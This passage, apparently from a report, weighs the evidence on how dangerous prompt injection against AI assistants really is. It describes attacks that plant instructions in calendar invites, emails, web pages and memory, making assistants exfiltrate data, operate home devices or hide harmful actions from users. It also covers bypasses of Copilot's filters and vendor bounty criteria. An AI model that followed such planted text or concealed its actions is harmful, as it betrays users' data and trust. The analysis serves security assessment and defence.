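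SafeBreach reported the attacks to Google on 17 August 2025, and on 14 November Google confirmed that improvements to its content classifier had mitigated them. According to SafeBreach, Google gave this work high priority, in contrast to its "Low/Low" rating in February. That doesn't show that Google had changed its mind about memory attacks, because the same report also covered opening a victim's smart windows and streaming live video of her through Zoom.

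Dash and colleagues tested four published defences against prompt injection, not including Google's, on attempts to poison memory. The one that best balanced detection against false alarms caught 67.67% of the attempts and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless text. Its detection rate fell to 42.50% for attacks worded as plausible facts or past experience, because such text contains no instruction for a filter to find. They recommend recording where each memory came from, so that software can treat entries from outside sources as less trustworthy.

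Rehberger had recommended in 2025 that Gemini ask for explicit confirmation before saving a memory. SafeBreach's attack shows that a spoken "yes" is not enough, because planted text can also control the question the user is answering. A confirmation that the app itself displays, naming the exact entry and requiring a tap, would be harder to fake, but it would be of little use to a driver.

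## Evidence that an attack would work outside a demonstration

SafeBreach showed that its attack on Gemini's memory worked, but it reported no real victim. Most researchers in these disputes have likewise demonstrated their attacks only on systems they controlled. Vendors who reply that nobody has exploited a flaw are asking for stronger evidence. The list below ranks the kinds of evidence between a researcher's video and a confirmed theft, roughly from weakest to strongest.

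| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A demonstration on the researcher's own account | The attack can work at least once in that setup | How often it works, and how many customers have that setup |
| Reproduction by the vendor | The result doesn't come from something odd in the researcher's account | How often it works for customers |
| Reproduction by a third party | Neither side's interests explain the result | How often it works for customers |
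| A success rate measured over many attempts | How reliable the attack is, or how hard a working one is to find | Whether anyone outside the test would bother |
| Use in the wild | Somebody with something to gain thinks the attack worth trying | Whether it succeeded, unless a victim or a log confirms it |

The order is only a guide, since strong evidence of one kind can exist without the others. For example, a web page with planted text counts as use in the wild even if no assistant ever followed it, and criminals may have no interest in an attack that works half the time in a laboratory.

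Third parties rarely reproduce attacks on hosted assistants. Coordinated disclosure usually keeps the details private until the vendor has changed its servers, and after that nobody can rerun the attack on the old version. PromptArmor's attack on Rovo is an exception, because PromptArmor published it without mentioning a fix, so other Atlassian customers could have tried it.

### "Invitation Is All You Need"

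"Invitation Is All You Need", an August 2025 paper on Google's Gemini assistants, is the best-known attempt to estimate risk from demonstrations. Nassi, Cohen and Yair wanted to overturn the belief that attacks on AI products are impractical. They attribute this belief to a decade of research into fooling image classifiers, which typically required full access to the model, expensive computers and rare expertise. They hoped to change opinion about AI products as a remote attack on a Jeep Cherokee had changed opinion about connected cars in 2015.

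In most of their tests, the attacker sends the victim a calendar invitation with instructions in its title. The attack begins when the victim asks Gemini about her upcoming events and Gemini reads the title. Some of the planted instructions took effect only after the user thanked the assistant, a delayed trigger that Rehberger had described. On their own accounts, the researchers got Gemini to delete a calendar event, open a window, switch on a boiler, stream video of the user through Zoom, and send meeting titles and an email's subject line to an outside server.

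The paper lists 14 scenarios, but the evidence for them varies. The disinformation scenario relies on Rehberger's earlier attack on Gemini's memory, which the researchers did not repeat. For phishing, they say the spam technique could be used with a different link. They only argue that the email theft could be extended into a worm, which would email itself to the victim's contacts, though it is one of only four scenarios they rated Critical.

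According to Nassi and his co-authors, 73% of the threats pose a High to Critical risk. In the paper's individual ratings, ten of fourteen threats, or 71%, fall in that range. Counting the Zoom scenario twice, since it was tested through both an invitation and an email, would give eleven of fifteen, or 73%. The difference is trivial, but it shows that the percentage depends on how the researchers divided up their list. The percentage does not measure the share of users or of real attacks.

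#### How the paper scores likelihood

The researchers adapted their method from a cybersecurity standard for cars. They rated each scenario's likelihood and impact, then read the risk from a matrix that combines the two. The likelihood score is the mean of six factors, each rated from 0 to 3, with higher numbers favouring the attacker. For the calendar attacks they judged the factors as follows:

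- Equipment: an ordinary laptop.
- Expertise: somebody with a bachelor's degree.
- Window of opportunity: unlimited.
- Knowledge of the target: the victim's email address.
- Implementation time: less than a day.
- User interaction: a frequent request, such as asking about meetings.

User interaction gets a 2 when the attack relies on something users do often. Four of the other five factors get a 3 and one gets a 2, so the score is

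Likelihood = (3 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 2 + 2) / 6 = 2.67, or "very likely"

Phishing is the exception because the user must also hand over her details. The researchers call this extensive interaction and give it a 0:

Likelihood = (3 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 2 + 0) / 6 = 2.33, or "likely"

The cut-off between the two labels therefore lies between 2.33 and 2.67. Thirteen of the fourteen scenarios are rated "very likely", so their risk differs only because of impact, which the researchers also judged themselves. They rated an opened window Critical for privacy, because somebody could photograph the user at home, and Severe for safety, because a burglar could climb in.

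Five of the six factors describe how easy the attack is to mount, and none measures how often Gemini obeys the planted text. "Very likely" therefore mostly means that an attacker would have little trouble trying.

One of those judgements also depends on a Google Calendar setting that lets users choose whether invitations appear from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user responds. The researchers thought most people probably keep the default, which is plausible, but only Google could check this.

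#### Averaging user interaction or treating it as a gate

An average lets a high rating on one factor make up for a low rating on another. User interaction is one factor in six, so moving it from 3 to 0 lowers the score by only half a point. An attack that takes no effort to mount but works only if the victim reads her password aloud to a stranger would score 15/6, or 2.5, if the other five factors were at their maximum. That is higher than the score of the phishing scenario the paper calls likely.

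A gate works differently. If the user doesn't do what the attack needs, nothing happens, however cheap the attack was. The chance of harm from one planted message is then a product:

Chance of harm = chance that the user acts × chance that the model obeys × chance that the tool completes the action

Suppose the model obeys the injected instruction half the time and the tool always works. If nine in ten users make the request the attack depends on, the attack has a 45% chance of succeeding (0.9 × 0.5). If it depends on a detailed request that one user in a hundred makes, the chance falls to 0.5%. The averaged score can't reflect this ninetyfold difference.

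Averaging is easier to defend for the paper's main attacks. Most people who use an assistant for their calendar will eventually ask about their meetings, so the condition those attacks depend on is nearly always met, and averaging and multiplying give similar answers. The researchers acknowledged the argument over whether such a request counts as a click and called theirs a "1/2-click" attack. Multiplying also requires probabilities that outsiders rarely have, whereas anyone can assign a rating from 0 to 3.

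A better method would estimate separately how many attackers will try and how many attempts will succeed. The factors that describe what an attacker needs help to predict the first, and they can reasonably be averaged. What the user must do affects the second, so the method should multiply the average by a value for it. CVSS does multiply by a user-interaction value, but the two values it allows are too close together to bring a score near zero, however much the user must do.

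The researchers also used the score to estimate the effect of defences. They assumed that Google would adopt several, including isolating Gemini's agents from one another and asking users to confirm actions that involve outside data. An attacker would then need serious AI expertise, a cluster of powerful processors, detailed knowledge of the defences and several months of work. Under these assumptions, the total drops from 16 points to 7, the mean drops to 1.17 and the label changes to "unlikely".

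SafeBreach reported bypassing Google's new defences less than six months after Google received the original findings. This suggests caution about how long a repaired assistant stays hard to attack. It doesn't disprove the estimate, because Google's defences differed from those in the paper and SafeBreach, which employs one of the paper's authors, already knew the product well.

#### Google's two descriptions of the same work

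Google received the report on 22 February 2025 and asked for 90 days to prepare its defences. In a statement that Nassi and colleagues reproduce on their project page, Google described the work as "theoretical indirect prompt injection techniques" and referred to a "focused, high-priority effort" to fix the problems. Before the researchers went public, Google added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of suspicious links and a classifier to filter out malicious instructions.

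The attacks made a product on sale to the public open a window, so "theoretical" describes them poorly unless it means that nobody had found a real victim. Google reran the original prompts, with many variations, to test its defences. Its statement doesn't give the success rate before the changes, which would have shown how theoretical the attacks were.

The high priority is some evidence that Google took the risk seriously, since moving several teams onto a problem is expensive. But Google also mentions working to aggressive timelines ahead of the coordinated disclosure, so it may have hurried because of the publication date as well as the danger.

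In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (April 2026), Gavish, a member of Google's security team, describes indirect prompt injection as an evolving threat that may need no direct input from the user and that a company can't "solve" and move on from.

### What one success proves

Because a model's responses vary, a single success proves that an attack is possible but gives little evidence of how often it works. An attack that succeeds on a researcher's only attempt might work just 5% of the time. If the researcher tried 200 times and filmed the one success, the best estimate of the success rate is 0.5%. Videos of the two successes would look identical, so a demonstration needs to come with the number of attempts.

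A vendor's failure to reproduce an attack has the same weakness. If an attack works 14% of the time, twenty attempts in a row will all fail about one time in twenty (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05), so twenty failures can't rule out an attack with that success rate. A vendor would need about 300 straight failures to conclude, with the same confidence, that the rate is below 1%.

#### A competition with 272,000 attempts

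*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models across 41 scenarios. The security company Gray Swan ran the competition with AI companies and government institutes. Each scenario gave the model an ordinary job, such as checking for urgent email, and let the participant fill in one piece of outside content. Participants saw the model's response and could revise their text before trying again.

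In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the model took the harmful action and its final reply hid this from the user. Software checked the action, and a second judge checked the reply. Participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Even the lowest rate matters if an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

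1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, ten attempts give a 5% chance of at least one success, and a hundred give 39%. At 8.5% per attempt, ten attempts give 59%. The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which real ones are not, because people learn from failures and reuse what works. It is still a fair first guess here, since each model's successes rose roughly in line with the number of attempts and did not level off.

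The success rate depends heavily on the denominator. Participants asked for a formal judgement on only 67,634 of their attempts, after seeing how the model had responded. Successes were 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of those submitted for judgement. Both figures are correct, but anyone comparing rates from two tests needs to know which denominator each test used.

Both figures also count failed drafts along with finished attacks, so they measure how hard it is to find an attack that works. A potential victim would want to know how often the finished attack works on her, and that rate could be far higher. Some of the strategies transferred across 21 of the 41 scenarios and to several families of models, so an attacker doesn't always have to start from scratch.

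Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn, and say the results do not represent real-world attack frequencies. The percentages shouldn't be applied to ordinary users, because participants could read the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause, while real attackers would have to find these things out. But "upper bound" is too strong for the averages. A small number of skilled participants produced a disproportionate share of the successes, and a criminal group would presumably resemble them more than the typical entrant. The test also excluded attacks that build up over several turns, and most scenarios didn't count harmful actions that the model disclosed to the user.

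The organisers tested models in a prepared conversation, not in the products people buy, which may add filters and confirmations. They also turned off extended reasoning in most of the models. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the competition has since become a regular event, with rounds up to August 2026. The published rates therefore describe an older generation of models. The AI company Reflection is co-sponsoring a new three-week contest to attack production harnesses, the software that surrounds a model and gives it tools. The results should be closer to what customers face.

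### Injections on the live web

Researchers can also look for text that people have planted online outside of tests. Four reports from 2026 describe such searches, and all four searches found planted text. The reports differ more in wording than in findings.

Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that collects two to three billion web pages a month, for phrases typical of prompt injection. Gemini sorted the matches and people then reviewed them, because most came from articles explaining prompt injection. The remaining cases included pranks and attempts to improve AI summaries, promote businesses or keep AI agents away. One site sent AI readers to a page that never finishes loading.

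Google found only a few attempts to steal data, and the example it describes was a website author's experiment. It did not see significant numbers of attackers using the exfiltration prompts that researchers published in 2025. Other pages contained instructions for assistants to delete the user's files, which Google thought unlikely to work. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no totals, so the rise could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Search Engine World's *Google Says Prompt Injection Moving From Theory Into Real Abuse* described prompt injection as no longer just a laboratory problem. Attempts do occur outside the laboratory, but Google attributed most of them to individuals running experiments or pranks.

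The academic survey *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl's October 2025 archive. The researchers confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, about eight in every million. Site operators had placed about four-fifths of these injections themselves. Cases from two search engines for internet-connected servers brought the total to 15,387 injections, which the researchers sorted by aim. One injection can have several aims.

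| Apparent aim | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protecting personal information or copyrighted content | 4,093 |
| Detecting AI bots | 3,096 |
| Overriding instructions for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Stealing data | 13 |

Nine of the 13 attempts at theft were only for the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model. On this evidence, many people on the public web want AI crawlers to leave them alone or praise them, but few try to steal data.

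Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the injections work. They took 100 pages, each containing a different injection, gave each page to 13 models in four formats and asked for a summary, for a total of 5,200 runs. The two closed-source models followed the planted text in five of their 800 runs. Small models followed it in 8% of runs when they received the page as plain text, which removes the clues that the instruction was hidden. In six cases a model identified the injection and followed it anyway.

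These tests used crude injections on models that could only write a summary, so they measure what is on the web today and provide little evidence about whether a skilled attack would work on an assistant with access to email.

Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* makes the most alarming claim, that attackers are "actively" weaponising prompt injection. Unit 42 is the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection against such attacks. Its strongest case, from December 2025, is a page advertising military glasses with a false discount and invented comments. The page contained 24 attempts to get an AI ad reviewer to approve it. Someone had tried to hide them, partly by assembling some of the text only after the page had loaded. This is a real fraudster using prompt injection for money, but Unit 42 says it knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack succeeded against a working ad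 checker.

Other pages in the collection tried to make an assistant buy running shoes, donate money, pay somebody $5,000 or delete a database. Unit 42 rated severity by what each page's author apparently intended, because defenders can see little of what succeeds. A short hidden comment telling an AI to delete its database therefore rates Critical, whatever its chance of working. Such a rating is not directly comparable to a CVSS score.

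*10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, by Forcepoint, another security vendor, lists ten verified cases with similar aims, including financial fraud and the theft of API keys, the passwords that programs use. Forcepoint found them by searching for four stock phrases.

All these surveys can miss careful attackers. A search for known phrases won't find an unusually worded instruction, and Khodayari and colleagues point out that a site can show planted text only to AI agents and an innocent page to everyone else. Google's archive also omits most social media. More importantly, most of the disputed attacks use private emails, calendar invitations, shared documents or company logs, which are not on the public web. The surveys are therefore good evidence about web pages but almost none about mailboxes. Microsoft's count of companies trying to plant recommendations in assistants'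 memories came from email traffic, which only somebody in Microsoft's position can search.

### "No evidence of exploitation"

When a flaw is disclosed, vendors often say they have no evidence that anyone has exploited it, as Grafana Labs did about GrafanaGhost. How much this means depends on whether an attack would have left evidence and whether the vendor looked for it.

In an attack that leaks data through an image address, several people could each see part of what happened.

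| Who | What they can see | What they can't see |
|---|---|---|
| The user | The assistant's final reply, and sometimes a list of its actions | Whatever the attacker told the assistant to leave out |
| The vendor, if it hosts the service and keeps records | The text the model read, its reply and the tools it used | The request for the image, which goes from the user's browser to the attacker |
| The user's employer | Connections leaving its own network | Why the browser made them |
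| The attacker | The stolen data | |

A lack of customer complaints is weak evidence that no attack has succeeded, because users are poorly placed to notice one. In Gray Swan's competition, most successful attacks had to leave no clue in the final reply. Dziemian and colleagues note that lists of an agent's actions are usually too long and complex for people to check. Companies also seldom show users a model's raw reasoning.

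The vendor's records are better, but the vendor has to know what to search for. When an assistant forwards a document on a stranger's instruction, the log shows the user's assistant forwarding it with her permission. To detect the attack, the vendor would have to compare the log with what she asked for and with the email the assistant had just read. An outside server's address in the assistant's replies is much easier to find. Where customers run the software themselves, as some Grafana users do, the vendor may have no records.

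A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose there is a 20% chance, before anyone looks, that somebody has exploited a flaw. If the vendor's search would find real exploitation 90% of the time and finds nothing, the chance falls to

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) = 2.4%

If a vendor's search would find an attack only 10% of the time, finding nothing lowers a 20% chance that one occurred only to 18%. The vendor could report that it found no evidence of an attack whether its search was this weak or much more thorough. A more useful statement would name the records the vendor searched, the period they cover and the pattern it looked for.

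Even a thorough search can only find attacks that have already happened. Coordinated disclosure is meant to get a flaw fixed before attackers learn of it, so when it works, there is usually no exploitation to find. The absence of exploitation therefore doesn't show that attackers would have ignored the flaw if the vendor had left it open. Google explains the crude attempts on the web by saying that prompt injection used to be difficult and AI systems were too unreliable to be worth attacking. It expects both to change, and predicts more frequent and more sophisticated attacks.

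## What vendors require before they call a report a vulnerability

A vendor usually decides whether a report describes a vulnerability before considering whether real attackers would bother with the attack. That decision determines whether engineers have to fix the behaviour and, in most cases, whether the finder gets paid. A vendor may reject a report even if the researcher shows that the attack works every time, because vendors and researchers often define "vulnerability" differently.

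### Vulnerability, model limitation and security boundary

The developer who blogs as mldangelo works on Promptfoo, an open-source tool for testing AI systems by attacking them, and defines a vulnerability much as vendors do. The word generally means that someone crossed a security boundary with a demonstrated effect, such as stolen data or an unauthorised action. Many researchers use it more broadly. According to the blog of TecnetOne, a technology company, they consider any behaviour that lets people manipulate an AI system beyond its intended limits a security concern.

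A security boundary is a separation that the vendor promises to enforce. Microsoft publishes a list of them for Windows, including the one between users, who should not be able to read or change each other's data without authorisation. Microsoft does not treat anything as a boundary unless it has named it as one. It calls some protections "defense-in-depth", meaning that they make attacks harder but have known gaps. If someone bypasses one of these, Microsoft does not normally issue a security update, because the attacker still needs a flaw in a boundary or some other method, such as social engineering. It may close the gap in a later version, and it pays bounties for some bypasses.

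A model limitation is a weakness that comes from how language models work, such as their inability to separate instructions from data reliably.

Suppose hidden text in an email makes an assistant tell its user that a meeting has moved. A researcher who uses the wide definition will call this a vulnerability, because an outsider changed what the product told its user. Someone who thinks in terms of limitations will call it a limitation of the model. A vendor who looks for a crossed boundary may find none, since no data left and the assistant took no action. But if the same text makes the assistant load an image whose address contains the user's mail, the attacker receives that mail, and the vendor will probably accept the report.

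The same limitation causes both versions, and only their consequences differ. A flaw can therefore be both a limitation and a vulnerability, like EchoLeak, which received a CVE. A vendor who replies only that a behaviour is inherent to language models has explained its cause but not addressed whether it harms anyone.

### Russell's four findings about Copilot

In January 2026 the cybersecurity engineer John Russell publicly disputed Microsoft's rejection of four reports about Copilot. TecnetOne groups them under three headings, probably because direct and indirect prompt injection count separately:

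- Prompt injection, direct or indirect, could make Copilot disclose its system prompt.
- A user could get around Copilot's ban on certain file types by encoding a file in base64, which rewrites any file as ordinary letters, digits and a few symbols. Copilot accepted the result as plain text, and the user could rebuild the file inside the session.
- A user could run commands in the isolated Linux environment that Copilot uses.

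Microsoft said it had judged Russell's cases out of scope under its published criteria, according to a 6 January report by the security news site BleepingComputer, relayed by the Japanese outlet Mynavi News. It said a case can be out of scope if nobody crossed a security boundary, the effect stays within the finder's own environment, or the finder obtained only low-privilege information.

Microsoft did not publicly say which of these grounds applied to which finding. Disclosure of the system prompt likely fits the ground about low-privilege information, and Microsoft states in its severity classification for AI systems that extracting a system prompt "is not considered to be a vulnerability". The commands ran in an environment that Microsoft had isolated to keep them from doing harm elsewhere. To cross a boundary, Russell would have had to break out of that environment or reach another customer's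 data from inside it, and neither TecnetOne nor Mynavi describes him doing so.

The upload bypass drew the most attention and is harder to classify. The user got back only a file she had supplied, which supports Microsoft's position. But whether the bypass is a vulnerability depends on the purpose of the ban. If the ban only keeps out formats that Copilot handles badly, bypassing it harms nobody. If it protects Microsoft's servers from dangerous files, or employers rely on it to keep certain files out of Copilot, bypassing it affects other people. Microsoft could have strengthened its case by stating the ban's purpose.

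#### What other researchers said

Another researcher agreed with Russell that the upload bypass was a vulnerability, according to Mynavi News. TecnetOne reports that an expert described a similar case, in which a Word document with an invisible instruction made Copilot behave erratically and crash. That case is stronger than Russell's in one respect, because one person can write such a document and another can open it. It did not involve data theft, however.

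Researchers on the other side called the behaviour a model limitation that nobody could eliminate without making Copilot much less useful. Mynavi News also reports a middle view, held by researchers who attributed the findings to poor input validation. They accepted that this is a vulnerability but thought it wrong to report each instance and demand a fix.

Russell answered the argument from limitations by pointing out that Anthropic's Claude rejected the same inputs. This is a good answer for the system prompt, because Claude is also a language model. He hardly needed the comparison for the upload bypass, because decoding a file and checking its type is ordinary programming. Still, a check at upload would miss some encodings, and Microsoft would do better to check files when the user rebuilds them.

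However, the comparison with Claude doesn't rebut Microsoft's stated position, which was that the findings fell outside its criteria. A product can be worse than a competitor's without exposing any customer to an attacker. Russell had good evidence that Microsoft could have built Copilot more carefully, but Microsoft did not deny this. Microsoft also did not say that the behaviour was unavoidable, although Mynavi News summarised its position that way.

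OWASP's guidance on system prompts partly supports Microsoft's position. According to TecnetOne, OWASP does not consider disclosing a system prompt a vulnerability by itself. Disclosure becomes a risk if the prompt contains sensitive data or if the developer relies on it to enforce security rules. Attackers can also work out many of the rules by talking to the assistant. Russell's finding would have been more serious if the Copilot prompt had contained a password, or if knowing its rules had let him access something he was not authorized to see.

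#### The report that Microsoft accepted the same month

Microsoft's treatment of Reprompt, the one-click attack that Varonis disclosed in January 2026, shows what was missing from Russell's reports. Part of this attack also bypassed a safeguard. The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) explains that Copilot's protection against data leaks covered only the first request, so the attacker's text told Copilot to do everything twice. The attacker's server then sent further instructions, which could request more data based on Copilot's earlier answers. The attack did not affect business customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot.

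Varonis showed that repeating a request defeats a filter, and that a stranger could use this to take a victim's data after she clicked a link. The attack therefore had a victim other than the researcher and crossed the boundary between two people's data. If Varonis had reported only the filter bypass, Microsoft might have closed the case as it closed Russell's.

### The written rules

Microsoft (2023) introduced a severity classification for AI systems, which it calls a "bug bar", to give outside researchers and its own engineers a common way to discuss impact. Google and OpenAI have also published conditions for paying bounties. These rules change often; Microsoft has revised its Copilot bounty page 15 times since launching the programme on 12 October 2023.

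| | Microsoft, Copilot bounty (revised 7 April 2026) | Google, AI bounty (October 2025) | OpenAI, safety bounty (25 March 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact the finder must show | Security impact on somebody other than the attacker | Harm such as a rogue action or theft of data | A harmful action or a leak of the victim's sensitive information |
| What the company excludes | Leaks of the system prompt; attacks that need extensive or unlikely user actions | Prompt injections and jailbreaks as such | Jailbreaks; content-policy bypasses without demonstrable safety or abuse impact |
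| Role of user interaction | Lowers the rating | Must not be significant for persistent manipulation | No separate condition in the announcement |

#### Microsoft

Microsoft rates a prompt injection Critical if it lets an attacker take another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, with no user interaction. If the attack needs one or more clicks, the rating is Important. The classification has no category for an ordinary request to the assistant, which leaves open the dispute over whether an attack that needs one is "zero-click." Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* offers $8,000 for a well-documented Critical report of this type and $4,000 for an Important one, so a finder can double her payment by persuading Microsoft that a routine question doesn't count as interaction.

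The quality of a report matters as much as the severity of the flaw. Microsoft pays $2,000 for a poorly documented Critical report, half what it pays for a well-documented Important one. Awards also depend on the type of flaw, with up to $12,000 for information disclosure and up to $30,000 for code injection. When a report fits several types, Microsoft pays the highest award. It asks finders to describe any special configuration, give steps that reproduce the flaw on a fresh installation, and explain how an attacker could exploit it. The flaw must work on the latest version, but Microsoft sets no minimum success rate.

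Some exclusions formalize objections raised in earlier disputes. Microsoft normally pays nothing for attacks that need "extensive or unlikely user actions", for flaws in user-created content or applications, or for prompt injections that affect only the attacker. Microsoft last made substantive changes to its exclusions on 16 September 2025, so essentially the same ones applied during the Russell dispute.

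Another, much broader exclusion lets Microsoft refuse to pay for categories of flaw for which it is "actively investigating broad mitigations". Microsoft is always working on defences against prompt injection, so it could in principle apply this exclusion to almost any report on the subject. It has paid for some of these reports, so it does not apply the exclusion that widely, but the wording gives a finder little basis for contesting a refusal.

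From 17 February to 18 March 2026, Microsoft ran a separate programme for Microsoft 365 Copilot, open only to participants in one of its hacking events. It paid nothing for flaws rated Moderate, and it excluded agents that a user had designed insecurely, so a researcher could not earn a reward by building a weak agent and attacking it.

#### Google

SecurityWeek reported in October 2025 that prompt injections and jailbreaks were outside the scope of Google's new AI bounty programme. Yet OODA Loop's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* lists, among its qualifying examples, an indirect prompt injection that makes Google Home unlock a door and an attack that summarises someone's email and sends the summary to the attacker. Both accounts can be right, because Google pays for what an injection does rather than for getting a model to obey it.

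Google's context manipulation category is directly relevant to attacks on memory. It covers persistent manipulation of an AI environment "without significant user interaction", according to Briefly's *Google will pay you up to $30,000 in rewards to find bugs*. Google could probably exclude Rehberger's attack on Gemini's memory because it depended on an uploaded document, but SafeBreach's notification attack would be more likely to qualify.

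When Google first extended its bug bounties to AI in 2023, it based the criteria on the attacks that its own testers considered "most relevant and realistic for real-world adversaries", according to Dark Reading. A researcher who argues that her attack is realistic is therefore partly disputing Google's earlier judgement of which attacks are realistic.

#### OpenAI and its 50% threshold

OpenAI (2026) launched its Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March for reports that pose a real risk of abuse "even if they don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability", so it can pay for a prompt injection report without deciding whether the flaw is a vulnerability. The attacker's text must reliably hijack a victim's agent and cause a harmful action or a leak, and the behaviour must be reproducible at least half the time. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* gives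 a maximum reward of $7,500 for severe, consistently reproducible reports that include recommended fixes.

The threshold spares OpenAI's staff from chasing results that worked only once. It applies to finished attacks, so a finder can keep improving her text until it passes, whereas failed drafts lowered the rates in Gray Swan's competition. The attack that OpenAI described in its article on social engineering worked half the time, which would put it right at the threshold.

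A small test can easily give the wrong result on whether an attack meets that threshold. If OpenAI tries an attack ten times and requires at least five successes, an attack with a true success rate of 50% will fail about 38% of the time, and one with a true rate of 30% will pass about 15% of the time. OpenAI did not specify a number of attempts in its announcement.

OpenAI's threshold is also a poor measure of danger for attacks that cost almost nothing to send. If an email works on one assistant in ten and a criminal sends it to 1,000 people whose assistants all read it, about 100 of them will lose data, yet the attack would fall far below the threshold. An attack that works nine times in ten but needs a rare combination of settings would meet it, though it might harm nobody.

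#### Anthropic

In February 2026, Anthropic said that the attack in LayerX's report on Claude Desktop Extensions fell outside its threat model. It based this on the permissions the user had granted, not on the severity of the harm. Microsoft could reach the same result because it excludes flaws "based on user configuration or action". There is little to dispute about system prompts because, as mldangelo points out, Anthropic publishes those of Claude's consumer apps.

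### Whether the injection is the flaw

Under these rules, vendors mostly reward reports for the harm that an injection causes. Joseph Thacker, a bounty hunter, explains the reasoning in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability*. He used to treat prompt injection as a flaw in its own right, but now thinks that about 95% of the time it is a delivery mechanism, and that the vulnerability is whatever the application lets the model do after a successful injection.

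In his example, an email assistant summarises a message that contains planted instructions. The same injection can steal data in three ways, each with its own fix.

| How the data leaves | Thacker's fix |
|---|---|
| The summary includes an image from the attacker's server | Ask before loading outside content, or load images only from trusted sites |
| The assistant emails the summary to the attacker | Make the user approve outgoing messages |
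| The assistant opens a web address containing the data | Forbid web requests, ask for approval, or open only addresses that the user supplied |

Fixing the image problem does not stop an AI agent from sending unauthorized emails. Thacker complains that bounty staff still close the later of two reports as a duplicate when both titles contain "prompt injection", which has cost him and his friends money. He advises hunters to name the specific bug in the title, for example "Unauthorized Email Sending via AI Agent". The need for separate fixes supports his argument, though he has a financial interest in having three bugs counted instead of one.

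Thacker allows for exceptions in which the injection is itself the vulnerability and developers can only reduce the risk. Suppose a company uses an AI analyst to read security logs and raise alerts, and an intruder writes a log entry that makes the analyst ignore him. The developer has no outgoing message to block, because the damage is a missing alert. Having a person check every log would make the AI analyst unnecessary.

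Thacker's friend Daniel Miessler replied on 25 November in *Is Prompt Injection a Vulnerability?* (2025). He first presents Thacker's view sympathetically, comparing prompt injection to a hose that carries poisoned water into a garden, with the weakness in the plants. He then gives two reasons for rejecting that view.

He mainly compares prompt injection to SQL injection, which has its own entry, CWE-89, in a standard catalogue of software weaknesses. He argues that nobody calls SQL injection a mere delivery mechanism, although it also arises because a system mistakes input for commands. To be consistent, he concludes, prompt injection must be classified the same way.

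Miessler also compares the model to the Pope, who has to walk among crowds. He argues that being close to thousands of strangers is a vulnerability even if the Pope accepts it as part of the job, and that calling it a vulnerability keeps people thinking about alternatives, such as a body double. He thinks using the same label for prompt injection would encourage developers to look for new designs, such as signed instructions, while calling the problem inherent may lead them to stop looking.

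The SQL comparison fits the general weakness better than it fits a report about one product because, as Miessler himself notes, prompt injection has no equivalent of parameterised queries. He also concedes that bounty programmes may need to see a specific attack and its impact, because they exist to deal with particular, urgent problems, while a company's wider security team has to consider every risk.

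Thacker and Miessler therefore agree on how a bounty hunter should write a report, and much of their remaining disagreement is about wording, though it has one practical consequence. A company that follows Thacker will work through the ways data can leave and may stop when it has closed them. Miessler's approach keeps the model's weakness on the company's list of risks after that, which matters whenever the harm lies in what the assistant tells people.

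Thacker's 95% is his own estimate, and the exceptions may already be more common than it implies. A planted memory that makes an assistant favour one supplier sends nothing out and takes no action. Microsoft's classification fits such cases poorly. An intruder who silences an AI security analyst takes no data and may perform no privileged action on anyone's behalf, so someone reading the classification literally could rate the attack neither Critical nor Important. Few vendors would want to defend that rating if a real break-in had gone unnoticed.

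### The Eurostar chatbot

Researchers can also claim too much. On 22 December 2025 the security firm Pen Test Partners published a report describing four security issues in the public chatbot of the train operator Eurostar. mldangelo replied that most of what the report demonstrated was not a vulnerability, and assessed each finding by what an attacker would gain from it.

- Pen Test Partners got past the chatbot's filter by altering earlier messages in the conversation, because Eurostar's server checked only the latest one. mldangelo agreed that the server should not trust the user's copy of the conversation. But the chatbot had no tools and no private data, so the attacker could only make it write different text.
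- The testers extracted the system prompt, which gave them nothing they could use.
- The chatbot's replies could include web code that ran in the browser. This was a genuine web flaw, but the testers had shown it only in their own session. HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes, excludes such self-inflicted attacks unless they affect other accounts.
- The server accepted made-up identifiers for conversations, such as "hello". An attacker might therefore be able to open a stranger's chat, but Pen Test Partners did not show this.

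mldangelo lists what would have changed the verdict: reading another customer's chats or bookings, changing a booking or issuing a refund, running code in someone else's browser, or a complete chain from injection to harm. Pen Test Partners had itself written that the issues "weren't desperately serious" and had worried mainly about features that Eurostar might add later. mldangelo thought that a fair conclusion for an internal review, but not for a public disclosure of vulnerabilities.

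The criticism is largely convincing. Like Russell, the testers showed that they could push a chatbot past its intended limits, but described harm to other people only as a possibility. Eurostar's customers would have learned more from a report headed "unsafe web code in chatbot replies". mldangelo rejected the firm's label but agreed with its recommendations, so Eurostar still had reason to change the chatbot.

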